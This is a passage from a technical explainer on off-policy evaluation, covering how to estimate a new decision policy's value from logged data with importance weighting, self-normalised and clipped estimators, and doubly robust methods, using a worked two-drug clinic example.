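# Off-policy evaluation: judging a new AI decision policy from logged data

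## What is off-policy evaluation, and what does it assume?

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating the average result a new decision policy would produce, using only records of decisions that an older policy made. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Examples include the software that picks the top story on a news site, a hospital's treatment guideline, and a bank's scoring formula for loan applications. The aim is to assess a replacement for such a policy before deploying it.

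Each logged record contains a situation, the action the old policy took, and the outcome that followed. When the new policy would have chosen a different action, the record doesn't include that action's outcome, which makes the new policy hard to evaluate.

Most testing in machine learning does not have this problem. A tester can score many spam filters on the same labelled messages, because whether a message is spam does not depend on what a filter did with it. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) worked with data from Yahoo's front page and called such data "partially labeled", because the log records whether the user clicked the displayed article but not whether they would have clicked any other article in the pool.

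The alternative is to test the new policy on some live traffic. Li and colleagues note that on a news site this takes substantial engineering work and may give readers a worse page, and that click rates change so much over time that two live tests are hard to compare. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, add that live testing does not scale to many candidate policies, whereas an analyst can reuse one log to evaluate all of them.

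In medicine, the objection to testing a new policy on patients is more ethical than financial, because a bad policy harms them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes such testing as usually infeasible.

To learn how the applicants it normally refuses would behave as borrowers, a lender has to lend them money. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a financial-technology platform that did this. It approved every application for three weeks, 5,999 loans in all, after previously approving about 37% of first applications. Few lenders would want to repeat that for each new scoring formula.

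Skipping the live trial and taking the old records at face value can be worse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. A scoring model's estimated rate of bad loans was about 1.4% when tested on past accepted loans, but about 21% on a representative sample of new applicants. The data were synthetic and the acceptance rule strict, so the size of the gap does not carry over to real banks. But testing on accepted loans should still make a model look safer than it is, because an old policy that accepts only the safest-looking applicants records only the easier cases.

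### Words and symbols

A *situation* is what the decision-maker knows when choosing, such as a reader's interests or a patient's test results. The *action* is what the policy does, and the *outcome* is a number that measures how well the action worked. The *logging policy* is the older policy whose decisions produced the data, and the *target policy* is the new one to be judged. A policy's *value* is the average outcome if it made all the decisions.

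The remaining idea, *potential outcomes*, comes from causal statistics. Each situation has one potential outcome for each available action, such as the result if a patient took drug A and the result if the same patient took drug B. Only one of these outcomes occurs, and the log contains that one.

Several research communities work on this problem, each with its own vocabulary.

| Term | Symbol | Other names in the literature |
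|---|---|---|
| situation | $x$ | context, state, covariates |
| action | $a$ | arm, treatment, intervention |
| outcome | $r$ | reward, payoff |
| potential outcome of action $a$ | $r(a)$ | counterfactual outcome |
| logging policy | $\mu(a \mid x)$ | behaviour policy, exploration policy |
| target policy | $\pi(a \mid x)$ | evaluation policy |
| policy value | $V(\pi)$ | expected reward |

Here $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the target policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The quantity that everyone wants is

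$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(a)\Big].$$

The formula averages the potential outcomes in each situation, weighted by the target policy's probabilities, and then averages the results over all situations. The data are $n$ records $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$, where the logging policy drew $a_i$ and $r_i$ is the potential outcome of that action. The formula uses $r(a)$ for every action, but each record contains it only for the action taken.

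The "average effect" in a medical trial is a special case, equal to the value of the policy "treat everyone" minus the value of "treat no one".

The choice of outcome matters a good deal in lending. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) suggests using the lender's profit. A refused application then has an outcome too, presumably a profit of zero, so the log has the standard form. Kozodoi and colleagues instead study repayment, and a refused applicant has no repayment record.

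Evaluating a policy is also a different task from finding one. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes a bank that has data from a profit-maximising policy and is considering one that gives different groups equal opportunity. If the bank has already specified the second policy, estimating what it would achieve is evaluation, which produces one number with some uncertainty. If the bank instead searches thousands of possible cut-off scores for the best one, it is doing learning, also called policy optimisation. Learning usually relies on evaluation to score the candidates, but it adds the risk that the winning candidate may have come first because chance error inflated its score.

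### A clinic with two drugs

Suppose a clinic treats one condition, giving drug A in 90% of visits and drug B in the other 10%. For now, assume the drugs are assigned purely at random. The outcome is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. Drug A succeeds in 50% of patients and drug B in 70%. The clinic has never given anyone a third drug, C.

The value of the logging policy is

$$V(\mu) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.52.$$

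In a log of 1,000 visits, we would expect about 900 patients on A with 450 successes and 100 on B with 70 successes, or 520 successes in total. The raw average of the log directly estimates the logging policy's value because that policy made the decisions.

A proposed target policy gives B in 90% of visits and A in 10%. With the success rates above, its value is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.68$. The log's raw average of 0.52 is a poor guide to this value because it mixes the two drugs in the old proportions, with 90% of visits using A, which the new policy would rarely use. If the success rates were instead 55% for A and 25% for B, the log would still average $0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.52$, but the target policy would be worth only 0.28. The raw average alone only narrows the target policy's value to between about 0.06 and 0.95.

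Instead of using the log's overall average, the analyst can split the records by drug, find a success rate of about 50% for A and 70% for B, and combine the two rates in the new proportions to get 0.68. This works because there are only two drugs, a lottery, and nothing else about the patients that matters. A news site has a large and changing pool of articles, and its readers differ in so many recorded ways that most combinations of reader and article occur once or never. Analysts then reweight the individual records or fit a model that predicts the missing outcomes, and often do both.

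### Four assumptions

All of these methods rely on assumptions as well as data. In *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) prove that a target policy's value equals a quantity computable from the logged data if three conditions hold. Their set-up also assumes a fourth condition, that every record is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution.

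**Overlap.** The logging policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take in the same situation, so $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. If the new policy gave drug C to everyone and the logging policy never gave it, the log would be equally compatible with a success rate of 0 and a success rate of 1. Some works, including *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025), assume a stronger version in which every action has a real chance of being taken in every situation. Evaluating a single policy doesn't require this, since nobody needs data on drug C to judge a policy that never prescribes it.

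A failure of overlap can also go unnoticed, because a formula may still return a number. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on the treatment of sepsis, gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always do treat them, so the records of those who died don't match the policy and drop out of the calculation. This removes most of the bad outcomes, and the policy gets an excellent score.

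**No unmeasured confounding.** The log must record everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Then, among patients with the same recorded situation, the choice of drug is unrelated to how well each drug would have worked for them. Suppose the clinic's doctors had not drawn lots but had reserved drug B for patients who looked robust, without recording that impression. The 70% success rate would then partly reflect the patients' robustness, and the estimate for the new policy would be too high. In lending, Kozodoi and colleagues point to staff who overrule the scoring model, for instance by rejecting an applicant because of a court judgment that the model doesn't take as an input.

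The assumption holds automatically if the logging policy chose actions at random, with probabilities that were fixed or depended only on recorded facts. This may well be true of a website whose software made every choice, but it is rarely true of a hospital. Analysts cannot check the assumption by inspecting the log, because the evidence they would need was never recorded.

A larger log does not help either. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) constructs a population in which outcomes are visible for only a quarter of the people, and half of those outcomes are 1 and half are 0. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so they do equally well on the visible cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the whole population and the second about 87.5%. If they are all 1, the figures swap. The visible records look the same in both cases, so an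 analyst cannot tell which model is better by collecting more of them.

**One patient's outcome must not depend on which drugs other patients receive.** If the condition is contagious and drug B also stops people from passing it on, then recovery rates in a clinic where 10% of patients get B poorly predict those in a clinic where 90% do, and the estimate misses the benefit of wider use. Statisticians usually combine this assumption with a requirement that each action be the same every time. "Drug B" in the log cannot mean a half dose in some records and a full dose in others.

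**The world stays the same.** The mix of situations must be the same when the new policy runs as when the log was made, and so must the chance of each outcome given the situation and the action. If the infection has since become resistant to drug B, the estimate describes how the new policy would have performed last year, before the resistance developed.

Hardly any real system meets this last condition exactly. On Yahoo's front page, new articles kept arriving and old ones disappeared, which violated the assumption of a fixed set of actions in Li and colleagues' theory. They did not analyse the effect formally, but reported that their evaluation method stayed very stable in practice. That is reassuring for a site whose logging policy had picked articles uniformly at random, but much less so for a log that is years old. A live trial has the same weakness, since its result also reflects conditions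 during the weeks it ran.

### Where the method comes from

Off-policy evaluation has its oldest roots in survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) dealt with samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. A surveyor who visits large firms more often than small ones can still estimate a total for all firms if she knows each firm's chance of being visited. A sampled firm that had a one-in-ten chance, for example, counts as ten firms. A logging policy resembles such a survey because each situation has several potential outcomes, and the policy draws one of them with a probability that the analyst may know. Machine-learning papers still cite Horvitz and Thompson for the weighting estimator they use.

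Statisticians who worked on missing data approached the same problem by asking why values are absent. Credit scoring still uses their terms. Repayment data are "missing at random" if, given the applicant's recorded attributes, the lender's decision was unrelated to repayment, and "missing not at random" otherwise. For a lender, no unmeasured confounding means that repayment data are missing at random. Meanwhile, medical statisticians were estimating the results of rules that adapt treatment to a patient's history, often using observational records for ethical reasons.

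In computer science, the problem grew out of the "bandit", a model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) credits the classic version to Robbins, also in 1952. Contextual bandits, the setting described so far, add a situation that the decision-maker sees before choosing. The name "off-policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to act well over a sequence of steps, which also introduced the harder case where one action changes later situations.

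Uehara and colleagues remark that researchers in statistics and reinforcement learning are often unaware of each other's results, although their objectives are essentially the same. Statisticians start with potential outcomes and list their assumptions about them, while reinforcement-learning researchers typically start with a model of how one state leads to the next, without writing down potential outcomes.

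## How does importance weighting turn an old log into an estimate?

Like the surveyor's firms, logged actions should count for more if they were unlikely to be chosen, but only if the new policy would choose them. The *importance weight* of a record reflects both conditions:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The denominator is the *propensity*, the probability with which the logging policy chose the action that it took. The estimate of the target policy's value is the average of weight times outcome:

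$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i.$$

In papers, this method is called inverse propensity scoring (IPS), inverse propensity weighting or importance sampling. Here, "plain weighting" refers to this method, as distinct from the modified versions below.

In the clinic example, where the target policy reverses the old 90:10 split between drugs A and B, a patient on A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and a patient on B gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. In a typical log of 1,000 visits, these weights make the 900 patients on A count as 100 and the 100 patients on B count as 900. The 450 successes on A then contribute 450 × 1/9 = 50, and the 70 successes on B contribute 70 × 9 = 630. The total is 680, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.68, the target policy's true value.

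The clinic hardly needs weights, because splitting the records by drug gave the same answer. Weights become useful when situations vary a lot. Each weight depends only on two probabilities for its own record, so no combination of reader and article has to occur twice. As Wang and colleagues note, the method also needs no assumption about how outcomes depend on situations and actions.

### Why the estimate is right on average

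Take one situation $x$ and average the weighted outcome over the actions the logging policy might take there. Only actions with $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ can turn up, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,r \mid x] = \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)>0} \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid x,\ a \text{ taken}].$$

The two $\mu$ terms cancel. If there is no unmeasured confounding, patients who received an action respond to it like everyone else in the same recorded situation, so $\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid x, a \text{ taken}]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid x]$. What remains is

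$$\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)>0} \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid x].$$

Overlap guarantees that any action missing from this sum has $\pi(a \mid x) = 0$, so the sum equals the sum over all actions. Averaging over situations then gives $V(\pi)$. Every record has this expected value, so their mean does too.

Statisticians call such an estimator *unbiased*. If the clinic could produce many logs of 1,000 visits under the same policy, the estimates would average 0.68, though any single estimate may be far from that value.

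### Why a single estimate can be far off

The variance of the estimate, which measures its spread across repeated logs, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[w^2 r^2] - V(\pi)^2\Big).$$

For the clinic, the bracket is $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{81} \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 81 \times 0.7 - 0.68^2 \approx 5.21$, and nearly all of it comes from the patients on B. With 1,000 logged visits, the standard error, the typical distance between one estimate and the average of many, is about 0.072. If the clinic had run the new policy on 1,000 visits and counted successes, the standard error would have been about 0.015. Matching that with logged data would take roughly 24,000 visits.

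A common summary of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted log:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the clinic, the effective sample size is about 123. Plain weighting is less precise than a sample of that size would be, since its standard error of 0.072 is what 42 live visits would give. The 123 fits the self-normalised estimator described below much better.

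This loss comes partly from the log itself. Wang and colleagues prove that when situations rarely repeat and the analyst has no reliable model of outcomes, no estimator can beat plain weighting in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Their constant is very loose, so another estimator may still do much better in a particular case, but it cannot make up for a log that contains few of the actions the new policy would take.

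The choice of logging policy can matter more than the length of the log. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a platform with 10,000 items and a target policy that spreads its recommendations evenly over the ten best. If the logging policy picks all items with equal probability, only one record in a thousand shows one of those ten, with a weight of 1,000. An analyst with 1,000 records expects a single match, so the estimate is often 0 or 1. When the logging policy instead chose among the ten items that looked best on noisy predictions, 1,000 records gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 records from uniform logging.

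A well-chosen logging policy can be more informative than running the target policy itself. Douglas and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the best logging policy takes each action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability times the square root of the action's success rate. In the clinic, this means giving B in about 91% of visits instead of 90%, which lowers the variance by less than 1%. The rule also requires knowing the success rates beforehand.

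Randomness in the logging policy doesn't help much by itself. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Making the logging policy more or less random only moved the median effective sample size between 56% and 52% of the log. It fell to 19% when the logging policy favoured different people from the target policy. The logs were synthetic, but the same reasoning applies to any log, because the weights depend on how often the logging policy took the target policy's actions.

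### Repairs and what they cost

The most widely used repair divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Suppose that by chance 110 patients in the clinic's log received B instead of the expected 100, and that both drugs succeeded at exactly their usual rates. Plain weighting gives 0.74, which is too high because too many records have a weight of 9. The weights add up to about 1,089 instead of 1,000, and dividing by that total gives 0.68.

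Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe two problems with plain weighting that self-normalisation removes. First, an estimate can fall outside the range of possible outcomes. In a log of ten visits where both patients on B recovered and four of the eight on A did, plain weighting puts the new policy's success rate at 184%, while the self-normalised estimate is 98%. Second, the estimate depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. In the log with 110 patients on B, plain weighting gives a success rate of 74% and a failure rate of 35%, which add up to 109%.

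Self-normalising introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. In the clinic, with 1,000 records, the bias is about 0.0002, and self-normalising cuts the standard error from 0.072 to 0.041. The gain is not always so large. In simulations in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalising reduced the error in some settings where weights were very high, made no real difference in others, and slightly increased it in still others. It mostly removes the noise that comes from the total weight, and this noise matters little if the average outcome is close to zero, as with rare clicks.

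Another drawback is that the records share a denominator, so they are no longer independent terms in a sum. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) attributes the shortage of guaranteed error bounds for the estimator to this dependence. However, in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) used the estimator to derive a lower bound on a policy's value, and on their test data the bound was tighter than its main competitors.

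A similar method subtracts a constant from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. The estimate stays unbiased if the analyst fixes the constant in advance. With a constant near 0.68, the clinic's standard error again drops to about 0.041.

*Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) credits the idea to a 2008 paper by Ionides. With a cap of 5, B's successes contribute 0.1 × 5 × 0.7 = 0.35 instead of 0.63, and the clinic's expected estimate falls to 0.40. The standard error drops to 0.040, but the estimate has a bias of −0.28, which collecting more records would not reduce.

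When outcomes can't be negative, clipping always pushes the estimate down. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, who put a floor under the propensities, which has the same effect, show that with exact propensities the estimate is on average at or below the true value. That may suit a cautious analyst, but it penalises a policy for being unfamiliar as well as for being bad. (Some methods for learning policies penalise unfamiliarity on purpose, which is a later subject.)

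Clipping works best when large weights are rare. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that the bias from clipping is at most the variance of the weights divided by one less than the cap. In the clinic that limit is 7.1/4, or about 1.8, which is useless because the bias can't exceed 1 when outcomes are between 0 and 1. Large weights are not rare there, since they belong to the 10% of patients who received the drug that the new policy would mostly use.

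*Shrinkage* moves all the weights partway towards 1. Moving them halfway turns 9 into 5 and 1/9 into about 0.56, and the expected estimate becomes 0.60, halfway between the old policy's value of 0.52 and the new one's 0.68. Shrinkage pulls the expected estimate for any new policy towards the old policy's value, so it understates both improvements and deteriorations. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, describe choosing the amount of shrinkage as a challenging tuning problem.

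The best choice depends on the size of the log, as the clinic's figures show. "Typical error" here is the root-mean-square distance from the true value of 0.68, so it includes both bias and noise.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error, 1,000 visits | Typical error, 1,000 visits | Typical error, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.68 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.23 |
| Self-normalised | 0.68 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.13 |
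| Clipping at 8 | 0.61 | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| Clipping at 5 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Shrinking halfway to 1 | 0.60 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.15 |

With 100 visits, shrinkage and a cap of 8 both beat plain weighting, but with 1,000 visits both do worse. An analyst with a real log can't draw up this table because they don't know the true value. That is one reason *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends self-normalising, which has no cap to choose.

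Analysts can also average several estimators while accounting for correlations between their errors, as Jeunen (2025) does in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*. On logs from one campaign at the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the combined estimate's confidence interval was 47% as wide as the narrowest interval from any single method. The gains on the retailer's other campaigns were smaller. If one of the estimators is biased and its uncertainty is understated, the combined estimate has the same problems.

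### Recorded and estimated propensities

A website's software can store the probability of each choice it makes, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". Hospitals have no such record, and many companies never kept one, so the analyst must estimate the propensities from the log, usually with a model that predicts the action from the situation.

Oddly, estimated propensities can work better than the true ones. In the clinic's log with 110 patients on B, the observed frequency of B is 11%, so B's weight is 0.9/0.11 ≈ 8.2 instead of 9. Weighting with the observed frequencies gives an estimate of exactly 0.68, because they correct for the accidental surplus of B patients. Wang and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Hirano and others that extends this advantage to large samples in general, provided the estimated propensities are good enough.

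That condition is hard to meet when there are many kinds of situation and some actions are rare. Strehl and colleagues work out the simplest case, an action with true propensity $\tau + \epsilon$ that the analyst estimates as $\tau$. If the outcome is always 1, the estimated average outcome is too high by $\epsilon/\tau$. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the propensity is 50%, but if the true propensity is 2% and the analyst uses 1%, the estimated average outcome is twice the true value.

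A company that can record its propensities has good reason to do so. In Li's benchmark, replacing exact propensities with estimated ones harmed plain weighting more than any other change. Plain weighting failed in about 6% of the test settings with exact propensities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, depending on the propensity model. This happened even though no true propensity was below 2%, so no exact weight could exceed 50.

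### Logs from a policy that was learning

Many logging policies shift towards whatever seems to work as the data come in, which makes simple averages misleading. Suppose a clinic tries drug B, which truly succeeds half the time, on one patient, and gives it to a second only if the first recovers. Half the time the record contains one failure, a success rate of 0%. A quarter of the time it contains one success and one failure, a rate of 50%, and a quarter of the time two successes, a rate of 100%. The average recorded rate is therefore 37.5%, which is below the true 50% because data collection stops after a first failure but continues after a first success, when a second patient can bring the rate down.

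Weighting removes this bias if the analyst uses the propensity that applied at the moment of each decision. The proof above still holds because it treats one record at a time, with $\mu$ as the learning policy at that moment. But the noise becomes harder to describe. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a trial that split people evenly between two equally good treatments for the first half, then assigned 90% of the rest to whichever treatment was ahead. The treatment that was ahead had later weights of 1/0.9 and a precise estimate, while the one behind had later weights of 10 and a much noisier estimate. Across repeated trials, a treatment's estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, and the usual confidence interval of two standard errors either way is no longer reliable.

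One remedy gives each record a second weight, which is smaller if the propensity at that moment was low. The resulting estimate has a small bias that vanishes in long experiments, and the usual confidence intervals become valid again under certain conditions. The method can't help with an action that the learning policy abandoned after a few tries.

Zhan and colleagues extend it to policies that respond to the situation. They simulated a target policy that always gives one treatment, which was best for 60% of people. As the learning policy learned that other treatments were better for the other 40%, it stopped giving them this one. Their weights then grew enough to spoil the whole estimate, even though overlap for the majority kept improving.

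### When the old policy never varied

A *deterministic* policy always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the clinic had given everyone drug A. The propensity of A would then be 1, every record would have a weight of 0.1, and there would be no records of B to weight heavily. Plain weighting would give an estimate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which amounts to assuming that B never works.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula. The estimate is off by

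$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)=0} \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid x]\Big],$$

which is minus the expected outcome from all the actions the old policy never took. They stress that this is bias and not variance, so neither clipping nor a longer log will cure it.

The estimate can be too low or too high, depending on how outcomes are scored. If the clinic scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1, the missing drug contributes 0, the best possible score. The same log then gives −0.05, which means a success rate of 95%. Self-normalising gives 50% under either scoring, but that is just the old policy's success rate, and none of these estimates depends on how well drug B works.

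Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that deterministic policies are common in large commercial systems. Their method uses the randomness in users' clicks instead of randomness in the policy. A site may always show three products in the same order, but customers click on each of them with some probability. In their worked example, 20% of users click the third product under the old ranking and 48% would under the new policy, so a purchase of it gets a weight of 48/20, or 2.4. The method requires good estimates of the click probabilities, and whether someone buys after clicking must not depend on what else was on the page.

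Changes over time are another source of variation. Strehl and colleagues show that if a site always displayed one advertisement on the first day and another on the second, with equal traffic, an analyst may treat the log as if each ad had a 50% chance of being shown. This works only if the two days' visitors are alike, which might not be true of a Friday and a Saturday. If the log has no such variation, the analyst can still put limits on the answer, as a later section explains, but can't estimate it by reweighting alone.

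### Checking the weights

A careful analyst looks at the weights before looking at the estimate, and makes roughly these checks:

1. The average weight should be close to 1. Its expected value is exactly 1 for any target policy if overlap holds and the propensities are correct, as *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) notes for a log of advertisements. In the clinic's log of 1,000 visits, anything between about 0.83 and 1.17 is ordinary chance.
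2. Actions should occur as often as the recorded propensities imply. If the software recorded a 10% chance of B in every visit and B makes up 20% of the log, the records are wrong.
3. The effective sample size should be large enough for the decision at hand, and no handful of records should supply most of the estimate. The usual confidence intervals are doubtful if the largest inverse propensity is very large relative to the number of records.
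4. After weighting, the people who received each action should resemble the whole population in every recorded respect. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) makes this comparison for each advertisement on features such as province and device.
5. The estimate should not change much when the analyst moves the cap or switches to self-normalised weights.

The order of the first and third checks matters. Suppose the clinic had given B in only 0.1% of visits. About 37% of logs of 1,000 visits would then contain no patient on B. All the weights in such a log equal about 0.1, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000, and the estimate is about 0.05 with a tiny standard error. The problem is detectable only from the average weight, which is 0.1 instead of 1.

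Li also found that the effective sample size, used as a warning sign, was fairly good at separating risky logs from safe ones but weak at ranking several candidate policies on the same log. The threshold for concern differed between data sets. With a poor propensity model, the warning could reverse, so that the settings that looked safe were the ones that failed.

All these checks can miss unmeasured confounding. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that if the analyst estimates propensities from how often each action appears in the log, the frequency check passes automatically and the average weight has an expected value of 1, whether or not a hidden factor influenced the choices. A log from doctors who reserved B for patients who looked robust could pass both checks, with B in 10% of visits and an average weight of 1.

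## What do outcome models and doubly robust estimators add?

An analyst who relies on importance weighting never has to predict an outcome. The alternative is to fit a model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the log, which predicts the outcome of any action in any situation, and to use its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This is the *direct method*:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

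In the clinic example, the outcome model can be as simple as one success rate per drug. With many kinds of patients, it would be a regression or a neural network.

The direct method has low variance because it never divides by a small propensity. For a model fixed in advance, Dudík and colleagues show that the variance doesn't depend on the propensities or on the randomness of outcomes. A model fitted to the log, however, is affected by chance variation among the patients in it. If the analyst estimates the clinic's two success rates from 1,000 visits, the standard error is about 0.041, the same as for self-normalised weighting.

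The drawback is bias that is hard to detect. Many fitting methods pull predictions for rarely seen actions towards the general average to reduce noise. Suppose a model of the clinic therefore predicts a success rate of 0.6 for drug B, when the true rate is 0.7, and correctly predicts 0.5 for drug A. Over the log, the model predicts an average success rate of 0.51, and the real average is 0.52, so it appears to fit well. For the target policy, which gives B in 90% of visits, it predicts 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59, when the true value is 0.68. The error is nine times as large because the new policy gives B nine times as often. In general, the analyst fits the model to actions the logging policy chose, then uses it to predict the results of actions the target policy would choose. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) make the same point in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, noting that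 the fitting does not prioritise accuracy on the cases that matter for the new policy.

A test on search-engine data in the 2014 paper by Dudík and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. For a small share of visitors, a major website randomised whether the top result was a web link, a news item or film information. The outcome was +1 if the user clicked the top result, −1 if they clicked something lower down, and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a linear model to the first million records, split another 200,000 into ten sets, and estimated the value of the logging policy itself, which they already knew. The direct method's estimate was 1.213 times the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across the ten sets. Plain weighting gave 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.041, so choosing the method with the smaller spread would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

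### Correcting the model with weights

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction and adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the logged actions:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

In a typical clinic log of 1,000 visits, the 100 patients on B do 0.1 better on average than the model predicted, and each has a weight of 9. The correction is therefore 100 × 9 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.09. Adding it to 0.59 gives 0.68, the right answer.

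The name comes from what happens when the propensities are wrong too. Let $\hat\mu$ be the recorded or estimated propensity, $\mu$ the true one, $r^*(x,a)$ the true expected outcome, and $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$ the model's error. Take one situation, and suppose there is no unmeasured confounding. The model's part of the estimate is

$$\sum_a \pi\,\hat r = \sum_a \pi\,r^* + \sum_a \pi\,\Delta.$$

The logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu$, the weight is $\pi/\hat\mu$, and the average residual is $-\Delta$, so the correction has an expected value of

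$$\sum_a \mu\,\frac{\pi}{\hat\mu}\,(-\Delta) = -\sum_a \pi\,\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\,\Delta.$$

Adding the two parts and averaging over situations gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\;\Delta(x,a)\,\Big(1-\frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Each term is the outcome model's error multiplied by the relative error in the propensity. If either error is zero everywhere, the estimate is right on average, and if both are small, their product is smaller still.

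Suppose the clinic's software recorded B's propensity as 0.2 instead of 0.1. The relative error is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the bias is 0.9 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = −0.045 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.635. Plain weighting gives about 0.37 with the same records, because its bias is the propensity error times the whole outcome instead of the model's error.

These expected estimates show that the direction of the mistake matters a great deal. The true value is 0.68 in every row, and A's recorded propensity is one minus B's.

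| Recorded propensity of B (truly 0.1) | Direct method | Plain weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.635 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 0.59 | 3.20 | 1.04 |

Overstating a propensity shrinks the correction, so at worst the estimate falls back to the direct method's. Understating it inflates the correction without limit. Once the recorded value is less than half the true one, the correction makes the estimate worse than the direct method's. In the last row, the estimated success rate is above 100%. Dudík and colleagues note that deliberately inflating the propensities slightly can be worthwhile because it also reduces variance.

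The correction can't help with an action the logging policy never took. If only the target policy prescribed drug C, the logs would contain no residuals for C, and the doubly robust estimate would depend entirely on the model's prediction for C. The correction also doesn't help with unmeasured confounding, which distorts both the model and the weights.

### How much precision a model can buy

Even with exact propensities, the model is useful because it reduces noise. Wang and colleagues write the variance of the doubly robust estimator, multiplied by the number of records, as a sum of three terms:

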